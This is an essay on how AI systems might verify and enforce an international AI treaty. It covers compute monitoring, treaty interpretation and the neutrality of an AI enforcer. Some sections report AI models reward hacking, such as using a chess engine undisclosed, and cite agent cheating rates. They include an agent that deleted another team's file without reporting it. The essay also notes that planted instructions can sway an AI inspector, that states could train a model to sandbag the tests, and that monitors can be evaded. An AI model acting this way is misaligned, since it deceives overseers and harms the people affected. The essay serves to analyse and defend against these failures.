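Nuclear arms controllers have tried to build a monitor that doesn't expose a state's secrets. The radiation from a warhead reveals secrets about its design, so a state can't show the readings to an adversary. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes CIVET, which analyses the readings behind an "information barrier" and gives inspectors only a go or no-go answer. Its hardware is simple enough for both sides to examine, but it works only for narrow technical questions.

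Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose using an AI model for questions that are harder to reduce to a formula. They have businesses in mind. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, and the company doesn't want the regulator to read its code. Adapted to a treaty, the procedure would go like this:

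1. The parties agree on a model, the exact question it will answer, the records it will read and the answers it may give, such as "yes" or "no".
2. They install the model on isolated hardware, and each party confirms that the hardware is running what they agreed.
3. The inspected state sends in its secret records in encrypted form, and the hardware decrypts them inside.
4. The model answers the question. A separate filter blocks any output that is not on the agreed list.
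5. The hardware erases the records and resets the model, so nothing carries over to the next inspection.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but a series of answers can reveal a secret. If a rival could ask whatever it liked, it could find one missile launcher among a million squares on a map with 20 questions, because each answer would halve the number of squares left. The parties therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how many times anyone may ask them.

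States also have to trust four things, starting with the hardware. The usual approach is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that other software on the machine can't read. The chip signs a statement of which program it is running, using a secret key that its maker built in. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) presents a working prototype that runs language models this way and leaked very little of the sensitive input in the paper's tests. The design assumes that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and does not address side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from a chip's timing, power use or radio emissions.

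Two banks could reasonably accept those assumptions, but China would have little reason to accept an American company's signature as proof, and the United States would have just as little reason to trust a Chinese chip. According to Cankaya, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

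Even an honest model will miss violations if the logs it reads are forged. So the records have to come from a device that the inspected state can't secretly alter, and the device has to cover all the relevant chips.

The model must also be good at the task. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, an early and fairly small Google model, to check whether a colouring of a network obeyed a simple rule. It recognised only 14% of the valid solutions. Models in 2026 are far more capable, so the score is out of date, but the parties would still need to test their chosen model on the treaty's own questions. They can't yet establish that a model is reliable by examining its internal workings, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) confirms, so a hidden loyalty to one side might go undetected. The inspected state also supplies the material the model reads, and could plant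 instructions in it to report compliance.

The output channel must also be trustworthy, because a tampered machine can convey extra information with even a bare "yes" by varying when it answers.

### A sealed room with rival computers

Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, has drafted a design that doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. Devices called network taps on a data centre's cables would compute a fingerprint, or hash, of everything that passes. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but it no longer matches if anyone later changes the data. The operator would keep the data, and only the fingerprints would leave the building.

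Later, the rival picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the matching data in a guarded room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the rival and one by a third party. Each repeats the original job and checks it against the treaty's rules, perhaps using an AI inspector. Plain glass-fibre splitters, which either side can examine under a microscope, send the same data to all the computers. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree. Before it goes out, the operator's equipment receives and retransmits it, which removes any signal hidden in the timing or the light. The rival gets a copy to confirm that the operator hasn't changed the message.

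Random checks are surprisingly powerful here. If a share f of the recorded work breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the work is illegal, the chance that 300 checks all miss it is about 5%. So after 300 clean checks, the rival can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the work is illegal, however big the data centre is. Ten thousand clean checks lower that limit to about 0.03%. Whether that is low enough depends on the total computing power, since 1% of the work done by a million chips equals the work of 10,000 chips. The calculation covers only traffic that the taps recorded.

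The design has gaps, and Cankaya published it partly so that specialists would point them out. A rival's computer could deliberately disagree with the others, leaking one bit each time. Cankaya thinks even a handful of leaked bits could matter, so the parties would have to limit how many such faults they tolerate. A failed check also doesn't show whether the operator cheated or a chip malfunctioned.

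### Which tools exist in 2026

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to check on AI development. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Baker and colleagues judge that the human methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, though it is hard to know how well they would work against a government that chose its accomplices carefully. Cheaters could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done.

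Some of that research is under way. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo says it is building a pilot that uses network taps and reruns jobs on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo develops these tools, so it has an interest in their success. Amodo also describes a test bed run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes the results, including failures.

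| Tool | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence | In use |
| Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Possible now if states allow access |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Require minor changes to existing technology |
| Network taps with rerun jobs | Amodo is building a pilot on one rack |
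| Isolated model that gives limited answers | Prototype by Duddu and He, which relies on the chip maker |
| Sealed room with rival computers | Draft design by Cankaya |
| Advanced chips that rival states both trust | None |

Assessments of Plan A's readiness differ more in tone than in substance. The Astral Codex Ten post puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away, and its author has recommended grants to organisations working on it. The AI Futures Project's list of further work for *Plan A* says that parts of the effort to adapt existing data centres are in progress but need more work, and that privacy-preserving AI auditing should be sped up. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites a bleaker passage from the plan's own assessment, which says that core work on physical inspection, side-channel protection and large-scale monitoring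 is either not started or not on track. One to two years is therefore best read as the time a serious effort would take, and little such effort exists yet. An account of a 2026 workshop, *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes the field as tiny and short of people and money.

### What the parties would still have to trust

Friedman thinks it is a mistake to call any such system "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust each other's initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and whoever classifies the evidence and settles disputes. They would also have to believe that the other side was not using inspections to gather intelligence.

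Some kinds of trust are easier to replace than others. Cankaya's sealed room lets each side rely on its own computer and on pieces of glass, which is better than trusting a rival's chip. No comparable method exists for checking that a state has declared all its data centres. A hidden data centre would have no taps on its cables, so the other side would have to rely on satellites, sales records and spies.

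Governments may refuse even a well-designed system. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, says China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. It also sees little interest from the United States, which is home to many of the leading AI companies and can regulate them itself. The sealed room might soften China's objection, because no foreign official would read the weights and they would never leave the building. But a foreign-built computer in China would still process them, and the Chinese government might well count that as access.

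Rivals could test such equipment together before they agree on any limits. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley recommends something similar for AI, but in short cycles, because the technology is developing too quickly for a two-decade process.

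## How would treaty text become instructions for a machine?

Good evidence can show what a state did, but someone still has to decide whether the treaty forbids it, and treaties are often vague. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not list poisons that nobody had invented, so they banned all toxic chemicals except those held for permitted purposes, such as medicine or farming. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar chemical therefore has to judge what it is for.

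Other vagueness is deliberate, because governments that disagree can sometimes sign only if each can read the words its own way. Security Council Resolution 242 is a famous example, though it is not a treaty. Its English text calls on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Israel has read the absence of "the" before "territories" as permission to keep some of the land, while Arab governments have cited the French text, which can mean withdrawal from all of it. A clearer resolution would probably not have passed. An AI enforcer that picked one meaning for such a phrase would settle a dispute that the parties had agreed to leave open.

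### The rules for reading a treaty

Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) set out the standard rules for interpreting treaties. These rules apply as customary international law even to states that never joined the convention, such as the United States.

- **Article 31** requires an interpreter to read the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes. The interpreter must also consider later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that shows such agreement, and other relevant international law. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning applies.
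- **Article 32** allows the interpreter to consult the negotiating record and the circumstances in which the parties made the treaty. This can confirm a reading, or settle the meaning if Article 31 leaves it obscure or produces an absurd result.
- **Article 33** covers treaties with official texts in several languages. Each text has equal authority. If they differ and the other rules don't help, the interpreter chooses the meaning that best reconciles them, given the treaty's purpose.

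The rules list what to consider without assigning weights, so two careful lawyers can follow them and disagree.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 shows how much can depend on such a disagreement. It limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, and Article V banned developing or testing any such defence in space. Article II defined an ABM system as one for countering missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which was researching space lasers, announced a new reading. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the definition covered only kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. In a statement attached to the treaty, the parties had agreed to discuss limits on systems using "other physical principles" if anyone created them. This "broad" reading allowed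 the United States to develop and test space lasers and required it to negotiate only before deploying them. Under the traditional "narrow" reading, the word "currently" introduced examples, so the ban covered space-based defences of every kind.

Both sides could draw on the Vienna rules. Sofaer relied on the attached statement and the secret negotiating record. His critics pointed out that American officials had for years described the treaty to Congress in narrow terms. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected the broad reading, and so did Senator Sam Nunn after studying the record. The administration defended the broad reading but kept its programme within the narrow limits, and Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond them. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

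So American politics settled the matter. An AI enforcer would have had to choose an answer in 1985, and either one would have deprived one superpower of something it valued highly.

### Three ways to write the instructions

MIRI's draft treaty against superintelligence puts a precise rule next to a vague one. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires parties to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the treaty's agency before starting them. The agency can also pause a run if monitoring indicates "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, but the article doesn't define "worrisome".

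Suppose a state reports a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the treaty's limit. Midway through, tests show that the model has become good at finding software flaws. The state says it wants the model to protect its own networks, but a rival says the model could also be used to break into everyone else's. Should an AI enforcer pause the run?

The parties could write the rules as computer code. Because 5 × 10²³ is below 10²⁴, the program would let the training run continue. The parties would have to replace "worrisome" with something measurable, such as a score above 50% on an agreed set of hacking problems. If the model scored 46%, training would continue. The people who wrote the code would already have decided the case, perhaps years earlier and without having imagined it. Code would also have advantages, since both governments could read the program, run it themselves and know whether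 they were complying.

States would also know how to get around the test. A state could train its model to do badly on the agreed problems or to score just below the pass mark. Even the numerical limit has gaps. The draft caps any single run of post-training (further training of an existing model) at 10²³ FLOP. A state could do an initial run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² each. The total would be 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the main limit, yet a program that checked each run separately would pass all eleven. The agency would at least know about the runs, since each is large enough to report.

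The drafters anticipated some tricks of this kind. Under the definitions in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, inspectors count FLOP in whichever of two ways gives the higher figure, so a state can't reduce its total by changing the number format its chips use. But the draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so a state could make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to reason without using any training FLOP. The drafters also worry that a ban limited to machine learning might push researchers towards methods that fall outside the definition.

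A second approach, suggested in *AI 2027*, makes **the treaty text the model's governing document**. The model would use the Vienna rules to interpret "worrisome" when the case arose. Article I could support a pause, since it directs parties to avoid activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, and nobody knows when further progress would produce it. But the treaty defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is far beyond finding bugs, and that could count against a pause. Even a perfect interpretation might not settle the question, because the clause allows the agency to order a pause but does not require it to. The Vienna rules cover the meaning of the treaty's words and give no guidance on how to use that discretion wisely.

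A party would exploit this method much as it would exploit a human judge, through the wording of its submissions and the sources it gave the model. But a government might also be able to copy the model and test thousands of versions of an argument on it before submitting the best one.

The third approach is to **train the model on decisions by an agreed panel**. The parties would appoint experts to rule on several hundred hypothetical training runs, and the model would learn to predict their rulings. If the panel had usually allowed defensive security tools but paused models that could attack systems unaided, the model would judge a new run by which group it resembled. In familiar cases, the model would be applying the panel's judgment. In an unfamiliar case, it would have to decide without a close precedent unless the treaty required it to refer the case back to the panel. A state could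 contest appointments to the panel, or disguise a dangerous project to resemble one that the panel had allowed.

Different methods suit the two halves of Article IV. Code is the obvious choice for a compute limit, if the parties also agree on how to add up linked runs. For "worrisome", copying the panel's judgement seems better than relying on the bare text, because the states would at least have chosen the panel's members. This would work best if the model learned how the panel voted as well as which side won. Cases where the model predicted a five-to-four split could then go to the panel itself.

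### What treaty-following agents would do

The fullest account of how a machine would read a treaty is in *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. It describes how AI agents that each state runs for its own purposes would check a treaty before acting. An agent would look for clauses its plan might breach and work through the plausible interpretations. If the text didn't settle the matter, it would consult other international law, or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the chance that the plan was a breach, and refuse to carry it out if that chance exceeded the limit set by the treaty. With a limit of 10%, for example, an agent that estimated a 15% chance of a breach would refuse.

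A shared enforcer could use the same procedure, but its interpretations would have to bind the parties, who would need to grant it that authority in the treaty. The Vienna Convention does not say who may interpret a treaty, so *Treaty-Following AI* finds no bar to a machine doing so to govern its own conduct. The machine's interpretation would not bind anyone else. An enforcer that acts when unsure would also penalise another government, whereas an agent that refuses to act when unsure inconveniences its own.

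Several of the difficulties the paper acknowledges come from the Vienna rules. An agent can apply a treaty's purpose only if the drafters have stated it; otherwise, it may find loopholes in the specific limits. Negotiating records are often scattered or closed to outsiders. The duty to consider other relevant law could require an agent to work through a huge body of treaties and judgments, some of which conflict, before every action.

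The rule about later practice also gives states a reason to tamper with the record of that practice. *Treaty-Following AI* cites the Pravda network, a collection of websites and accounts that has published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence what AI models learn. Tests found leading chatbots repeating false narratives at least 33% of the time. Nobody appears to have run such a campaign to change the meaning of a treaty, but it would use the same technique. The proposed defence is to let agents rely only on authenticated records of what the parties have done.

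Interpretation can also be partisan. Government lawyers often look for the most favourable interpretation they can defend, and according to the paper, states probably would not deploy agents that ignored their interests altogether. Two countries' agents might then follow the same clause but behave differently. A single enforcer would at least apply one interpretation to every country, although it might have national biases of its own.

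The hardest problem is that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The models correctly described how to identify such rules and gave plausible answers. Further questioning showed that they had searched the literature generally, including reports by non-profits, instead of looking at what states do and believe they must do. *Treaty-Following AI* offers the pragmatic reply that the parties could test an agent until they accepted its answers, however it reached them. People can't see inside a judge's head either. That is a fair point, but a state about to lose an important case will want reasons it can check, and the case may be unlike anything in the tests.

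Even so, the paper predicts that capable AI legal agents will arrive fairly soon. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading student contest in international law. The arguments received average to superior scores, some close to perfect, though the judges thought the legal analysis was weaker than the organisation and clarity.

The paper's remedies resemble the panel method. States could write much longer treaties, since a machine can consult thousands of pages. They could also use Article 31's provision for special meanings to define terms such as "self-replication", and set up a human tribunal whose rulings the agents must follow. The tribunal could decide hypothetical cases before real ones arise. Longer treaties, however, are more likely to contain clauses that conflict.

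### Does the same question get the same answer?

A treaty enforcer should not change its verdict because someone rephrased the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models for this with 138 invented insurance disputes. One dispute asks whether a policy that covers car accessories "while in or on the car" covers a driver's satellite navigation unit damaged in an accident. They put each dispute to every model in nine wordings, for instance by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes", asking whether the driver was *not* covered, or swapping the order of two options. Answers were consistent across all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. They also matched the answers of 1,338 human participants only moderately at best.

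These results probably make the problem look worse than it is in 2026. Fourteen of the models had openly available weights, and the other was GPT-4, which is now very old. The researchers took the first word of each answer as the verdict, so the models could not reason before answering, and some of the wordings tested little more than the ability to follow a double negative. Treaty interpretation also involves more than ordinary meaning. Still, Purushothama and colleagues are right to warn that an interested party could exploit this sensitivity, since every party to a treaty dispute has a stake in the outcome.

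Even if the wording were fixed, a model could still interpret it inconsistently. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models exactly the same legal question repeatedly and found that a model sometimes ruled for one side and then for the other. A legal expert reviewed pairs of these contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. One of the models, Gemini 1.5, was less stable on longer questions, which is a concern because the file in a treaty case would be very long.

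The expert's verdict suggests that part of the instability comes from the law. Close cases have two defensible answers, and judges disagree about them too. But a court rules on a case once, while a model can be run repeatedly. If a model favours a state in 30% of runs and the state can submit its case three times, its chance of winning at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The parties could cheaply prevent states from exploiting this by running every case many times, with wordings from both sides, and referring it to people if the answers differed.

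### Following the words and defeating the purpose

An enforcer that reads its instructions consistently might still satisfy them in a way that nobody intended. This is called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For instance, an AI enforcer told to minimise unresolved complaints could dismiss them all.

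Sometimes a model departs from the intent of an instruction because the wording is unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game would measure "your ability". Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then defined the model's own ability as what it could work out with its own knowledge and reasoning. In five further attempts, Astra never used the program, and it lost. Five games is a small sample, but the result supports defining terms in the treaty. However, drafters would have to know which phrases will cause trouble. Efroni's benchmark uses coding tasks with deliberately planted, detectable loopholes, partly to test whether instructions can also prevent exploits that their writers did not foresee.

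The broadest current figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

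The scores count agents that overstep a boundary as well as those that defeat a task's purpose, and none of the tasks involved a treaty. The scores still show that the choice of model matters a great deal. Even the best score, 0.8%, would be worrying in an enforcer, because a system that made 1,000 decisions a day would cheat in about eight of them if that rate carried over.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such behaviour. In a common form of training, a model earns a reward for finishing its task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Training then favours breaking the rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the same calculation faced by a state tempted to cheat on a treaty. A model trained this way can come to treat rules as obstacles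 rather than as evidence of what their makers wanted, which is close to the opposite of the good faith that Article 31 requires. Baum adds that extra training in following rules may not fix this, because a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to respect the rules only in one of them.

The low scores at the top of Gray Swan's list suggest that developers can reduce the problem a good deal. But a treaty enforcer would need to resist shortcuts that no tester had thought of, when a government was looking for them.

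### Who changes the instructions?

Any limit written for today's AI will eventually be outdated. If developers find a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP will allow models that once took 10²⁵. The ABM Treaty could be amended only if both governments agreed, and when technology changed, the United States tried to reinterpret the treaty instead.

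MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows much faster changes. The agency's Director-General could change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If they had not reached consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough, and neither the United States nor China would have a veto. This might keep the rules up to date, but a great power may not sign a treaty whose limits other countries can tighten over its objections.

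With rules in code, an approved change appears as a new number that everyone can see. If the model works from the treaty text, the parties can adopt a joint statement about what a term means, which Article 31 requires an interpreter to take into account. A panel can issue new rulings, but these may gradually give the treaty a meaning its members never agreed to. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions the World Trade Organization, whose judges came to play a large part in interpreting an agreement that formally reserved that role for member governments. The organization's appeals body later became the subject of a bitter political dispute.

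Replacing the model could also change the rules without a vote. A newer model might apply "worrisome" more strictly than the old one, even if the text and the panel's rulings stayed the same. Before installing it, the parties could run it on past cases and treat every changed verdict as a proposed amendment, which the Council would have to accept or reject.

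## What would count as neutral?

Even if two rivals agree on what a treaty means, each will worry that the enforcer will go easier on the other. A neutral enforcer would base its findings on what a state did and what the treaty required of it, and would reach the same finding about any other state in the same position. Governments have been trying to secure this kind of neutrality from human judges and inspectors for about a century. Their rules are a sensible place to start, though some are poorly suited to a machine.

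### How a court tries to keep its judges impartial

The Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) protects the court's fifteen judges from government pressure. They may not hold political office or any other job, nobody can cut their pay during their nine-year terms, and only a unanimous vote of the other judges can dismiss them. However, they can stand for re-election, which gives them some reason to please governments.

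The appointment rules are meant to produce a balanced bench. No two judges may come from the same country, and candidates need an absolute majority in both the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Council's permanent members have no veto in this vote. The electors must also consider whether the bench as a whole represents the world's main civilisations and legal systems.

Judges must recuse themselves, meaning step aside because of a conflict of interest, if they have already acted for one side in a case, but they can sit in a case involving their own country. If only one party has a national on the bench, the other may appoint a judge for that case, known as a judge ad hoc. If neither has one, each may appoint one.

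The arrangement tries to balance national loyalty instead of eliminating it. Suppose two states each add a judge ad hoc to a bench of fifteen, and each of these judges always votes for the state that appointed them. A state then needs nine votes out of seventeen to win. It starts with one, so it needs eight of the original fifteen, the same majority it would have needed anyway. But Elihu Lauterpacht, whom Bosnia appointed in its genocide case against Yugoslavia, thought a judge ad hoc should remain impartial while making sure that the court fully considered every relevant argument for the appointing state.

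The Court must give reasons for its judgments, and judges who disagree can publish their own reasons. Judgments cannot be appealed, and a state can ask the Court to revise one only if a decisive fact comes to light that neither the Court nor that state knew at the time.

### Do the judges favour their own countries?

Judges on the International Court of Justice usually vote for their own countries. The British judge Arnold McNair was an exception in 1952, when he voted against Britain in its oil dispute with Iran. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) statistically analysed votes in the Court's cases since 1946. They tested whether judges were more likely to support a state that had appointed them, or one that resembled their own country. If a state's own judge supports it far more often than judges with no connection to the dispute do, the merits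 of the case can't easily explain the difference.

Posner and de Figueiredo found that judges voted for their home states about 90% of the time. They also found strong evidence that judges favour states about as wealthy as their own, and weaker evidence that judges favour states with similar political systems or cultures. They found little or no evidence that military alliances affected votes.

Ma and Guo (2017), in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, repeated the exercise for cases from 2005 to 2016. They again found strong evidence that judges favour their home or appointing states, and also that judges favour states that share their home country's majority language.

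None of this proves that judges take orders from their governments. A state will naturally choose a judge ad hoc whose legal views already suit it, and people trained in similar legal systems may honestly read a treaty the same way. But the losing state is no better off if the bias is sincere. Appointing judges ad hoc can balance the two parties' loyalists against each other, but it can't correct a tendency among the other judges to favour rich countries, or countries that speak their language. An AI enforcer might have a similar problem if most of its training data came from one part of the world.

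### Inspectors, and the right to refuse them

Inspectors have to enter a country that may regard them as spies, so treaties give that country some say over who comes. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives a state 30 days to reject any proposed inspector, without having to say why. The state can also object to an inspector later, with 30 days' notice, but once it has been told of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from that team. Inspectors must keep to a written mandate, and the state may examine their equipment at the border and turn away anything that doesn't match the approved description.

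The IAEA's model agreement (reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists) also requires the state's consent to each inspector. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's Board of Governors can take up the matter. Most disputes can go to three arbitrators, but a state can't use arbitration to challenge a Board finding that the agency is unable to rule out a diversion of nuclear material, which is probably the finding it would most want to challenge.

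In September 2023, Iran used its right of refusal, a rule meant to protect states from biased inspectors, to dismiss some of the people who best understood its enrichment plants. The IAEA said Iran had removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors in the country, who were experts in enrichment technology. The agency condemned the decision but acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed it. A diplomat quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2023) said that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors, and there were already no Americans or Britons.

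Changing the inspectors may not help if the state's grievance is with the agency. Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reports that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation was still resisting inspections in late November. A government that has been bombed may judge the agency's neutrality by how the agency responds to the bombing.

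The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) lost its reputation for neutrality partly because of its equipment. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to oversee Iraq's disarmament. In January 1999, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that the intelligence had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. The Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment to intercept coded Iraqi radio traffic. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

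A second operation was harder to defend. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, cites a Washington Post report that American technicians installed equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and hid antennas in it to eavesdrop on Iraqi commanders. The eavesdropping had nothing to do with finding banned weapons, and UNSCOM's leaders denied knowing about it. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, claimed that the CIA had also placed covert operatives on inspection teams, though CBS News noted that he did not offer proof of everything he alleged.

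Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, before these reports appeared, so the reports can't fully explain the breakdown, but they made UNSCOM much harder to defend. A UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors where possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, as the Washington Institute describes.

The UNSCOM scandal was about where the data went, and the findings about Iraqi weapons could still have been entirely correct. An AI enforcer could fail in the same way if it judged both parties accurately but passed one party's secrets to the other, and testing its verdicts for bias would not reveal the leak.

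### Do states usually want neutral inspectors?

States often prefer to inspect each other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to examine 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties made between 1959 and 2015, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. The parties' own inspectors did the work 95% of the time in bilateral treaties. International organisations supplied inspectors in 47.4% of cases under multilateral treaties and 4.9% under bilateral ones.

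Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the reason is partly practical. Two states can manage mutual inspections, but hundreds of such arrangements would be hard to coordinate. Findings from a neutral body are also harder to dismiss as political. The figures suggest that a treaty between only the United States and China would depart from past practice if it used a neutral enforcer, whereas one with many members would not. They can't show whether either kind of inspector works better, because states choose the kind that suits the treaty.

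The same data suggest another advantage of an institution. States can often demand a special inspection of a suspected cheat, but they tend not to if the suspect has a powerful ally. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that nobody has to make an accusation. This would be more neutral, as long as the trigger was equally sensitive in every country.

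### Which of these rules make sense for a machine?

The rules that carry over best concern the job itself. An AI enforcer can have a written mandate, ask only for the records it needs and give reasons. However, a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, as the research on legal agents found. A state's right to check inspectors' equipment matters even more if the inspector is an AI system. The state would need to confirm that the software it received was the version everyone had approved, and the other parties would need to confirm that nobody had added a hidden way to communicate.

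Secure pay, long terms and a solemn promise to be impartial would do little to keep an AI system neutral, because it has no career. Equivalent protection would have to cover whatever could be used to influence it, such as its training, servers and electricity supply.

A human judge with a conflict of interest steps aside and the other judges hear the case, but a single AI enforcer would have no replacement. Conflicts could also be common. Under a treaty limiting AI development, the accused might be the company that trained the enforcer. One copy of a model might also draft a government's defence while another copy judges the case, two roles that the ICJ would not allow one person to hold in the same case.

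Some evidence suggests that this second conflict matters. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,245 profiles across 24 occupations in which models systematically favoured job applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality. The measured bias ranged from 67% to 82%. If that carried over to legal arguments, a state could gain an advantage by using the enforcer's model to write its submissions. The parties could reduce this bias by having a different model rewrite both sides' submissions in a standard form, or by sending such cases to people.

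The right to refuse an inspector changes even more. Iran could reject a named person and still receive other inspectors, but a state that rejects the only AI enforcer blocks enforcement altogether. It would make more sense for each party to object to candidate models before the treaty takes effect, or to choose from an approved pool. As with chemical inspections, the choice should be final once an inspection has been announced.

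Balanced appointment is even harder, because fifteen copies of one model lack the diversity of fifteen judges from different countries. The parties could each choose some of the training material and write some of the tests, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a mixture of sources has produced a balanced judge. They could also borrow the idea of the judge ad hoc and let each state supply a non-voting model to argue its case during deliberations.

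Appeals have the same problem, because a model reviewing its own decision would probably repeat its mistake. They would have to go to a different model or a human panel.

### Three tests

An AI enforcer has one large advantage over a judge because the parties can test it on the same case twice, with the countries reversed the second time. Posner and de Figueiredo could not test the International Court of Justice this way, so they had to infer bias from decades of votes.

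One test of neutrality is to take a case in which State A accuses State B and swap the two names throughout the file, changing nothing else. A neutral enforcer should reach the same finding about the same conduct. If the parties tested 300 randomly chosen cases this way and no finding changed, they could be about 95% confident that the swap would change the finding in fewer than 1% of similar cases. The calculation is the same as for the random checks on data centres.

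Hiding the names altogether is a simpler precaution, but it would often fail because details such as the make of the chips or the layout of the power grid could reveal the country. The parties should probably do both. They should also compare the changes with those caused by harmless rewording, since models can be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to nationality.

A neutral enforcer should reach the same finding whether it reads a file in English, Chinese or Russian. To test this, bilingual speakers would have to check the translations, and the parties would first have to resolve any differences between the treaty's official texts. Otherwise, a different finding might be a correct reading of a different text.

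One test of neutrality is whether the enforcer's error rates are the same for every party. It should be equally likely to wrongly accuse any party that has complied, and it should miss the same share of each party's real violations. This test requires many cases where the right answer is known, such as staged inspections. If the true false-alarm rates were 2% for one state and 4% for another, testers would need about 1,100 compliant cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Real treaties produce far fewer disputes than that, so most of the evidence would come from simulations. Even with equal error rates, a state that the enforcer examined more often would face more false accusations.

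A system that never finds a breach would pass the first two tests, because its answer stays the same whatever the names or language, but it would be useless. Only the count of missed violations would reveal this problem. The tests also would not reliably catch a model with a hidden loyalty that behaved well until a particular case arose.

### How current models do

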